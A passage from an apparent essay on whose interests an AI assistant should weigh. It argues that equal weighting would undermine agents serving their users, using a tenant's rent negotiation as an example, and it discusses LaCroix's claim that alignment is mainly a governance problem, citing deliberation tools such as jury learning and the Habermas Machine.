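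The proposal to give everybody's interests equal weight, whether or not they are the system's principals, would make most assistants useless to the people who use them. Suppose a tenant asks an agent to negotiate her rent. Every pound she saves costs her landlord a pound, so if the two are equally well off, an agent that gave them equal weight would have no reason to bargain for her. If she asked it to book a £3,000 holiday, it might conclude that spending the money on mosquito nets would do more good.

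Giving the landlord a smaller weight causes a different problem. With a weight of 0.2, the agent would accept a change to the lease that saved the tenant £21 and cost the landlord £100. Human agents usually avoid such calculations by working for their client within limits, such as not lying or making threats. Equal weight for everyone can then guide the choice of those limits, as when a legislature decides what all lawyers may do for their clients. Equal weighting is more plausible there, but the same rules can still produce unequal results if a rich landlord's agent negotiates better than a poor tenant's.

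The case for equal weights would be stronger if a few very powerful systems made decisions for everyone, because no other agent would speak for the people who lose. LaCroix objects that "the values of humanity" can't guide a system, because the values everyone shares are either non-existent or too vague to act on. This is a good argument against looking for values on which everyone agrees, but it doesn't rule out a weighted sum of people's utilities, which needs a common unit but not agreement.

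LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a problem of governance, because institutions have to decide whose interests count and let people contest the decision. Some of the methods he cites are meant to keep disagreements visible. Jury learning records different evaluators' judgements separately instead of averaging them, and the Habermas Machine is designed to imitate democratic deliberation by drawing out competing views and revising them. With these methods, a police force can learn that residents object to a patrol plan and why. If the residents still object after the discussion, the force must decide whether to send the patrols, and the residents' influence on that decision depends on whether they have a vote, a veto or only a hearing.
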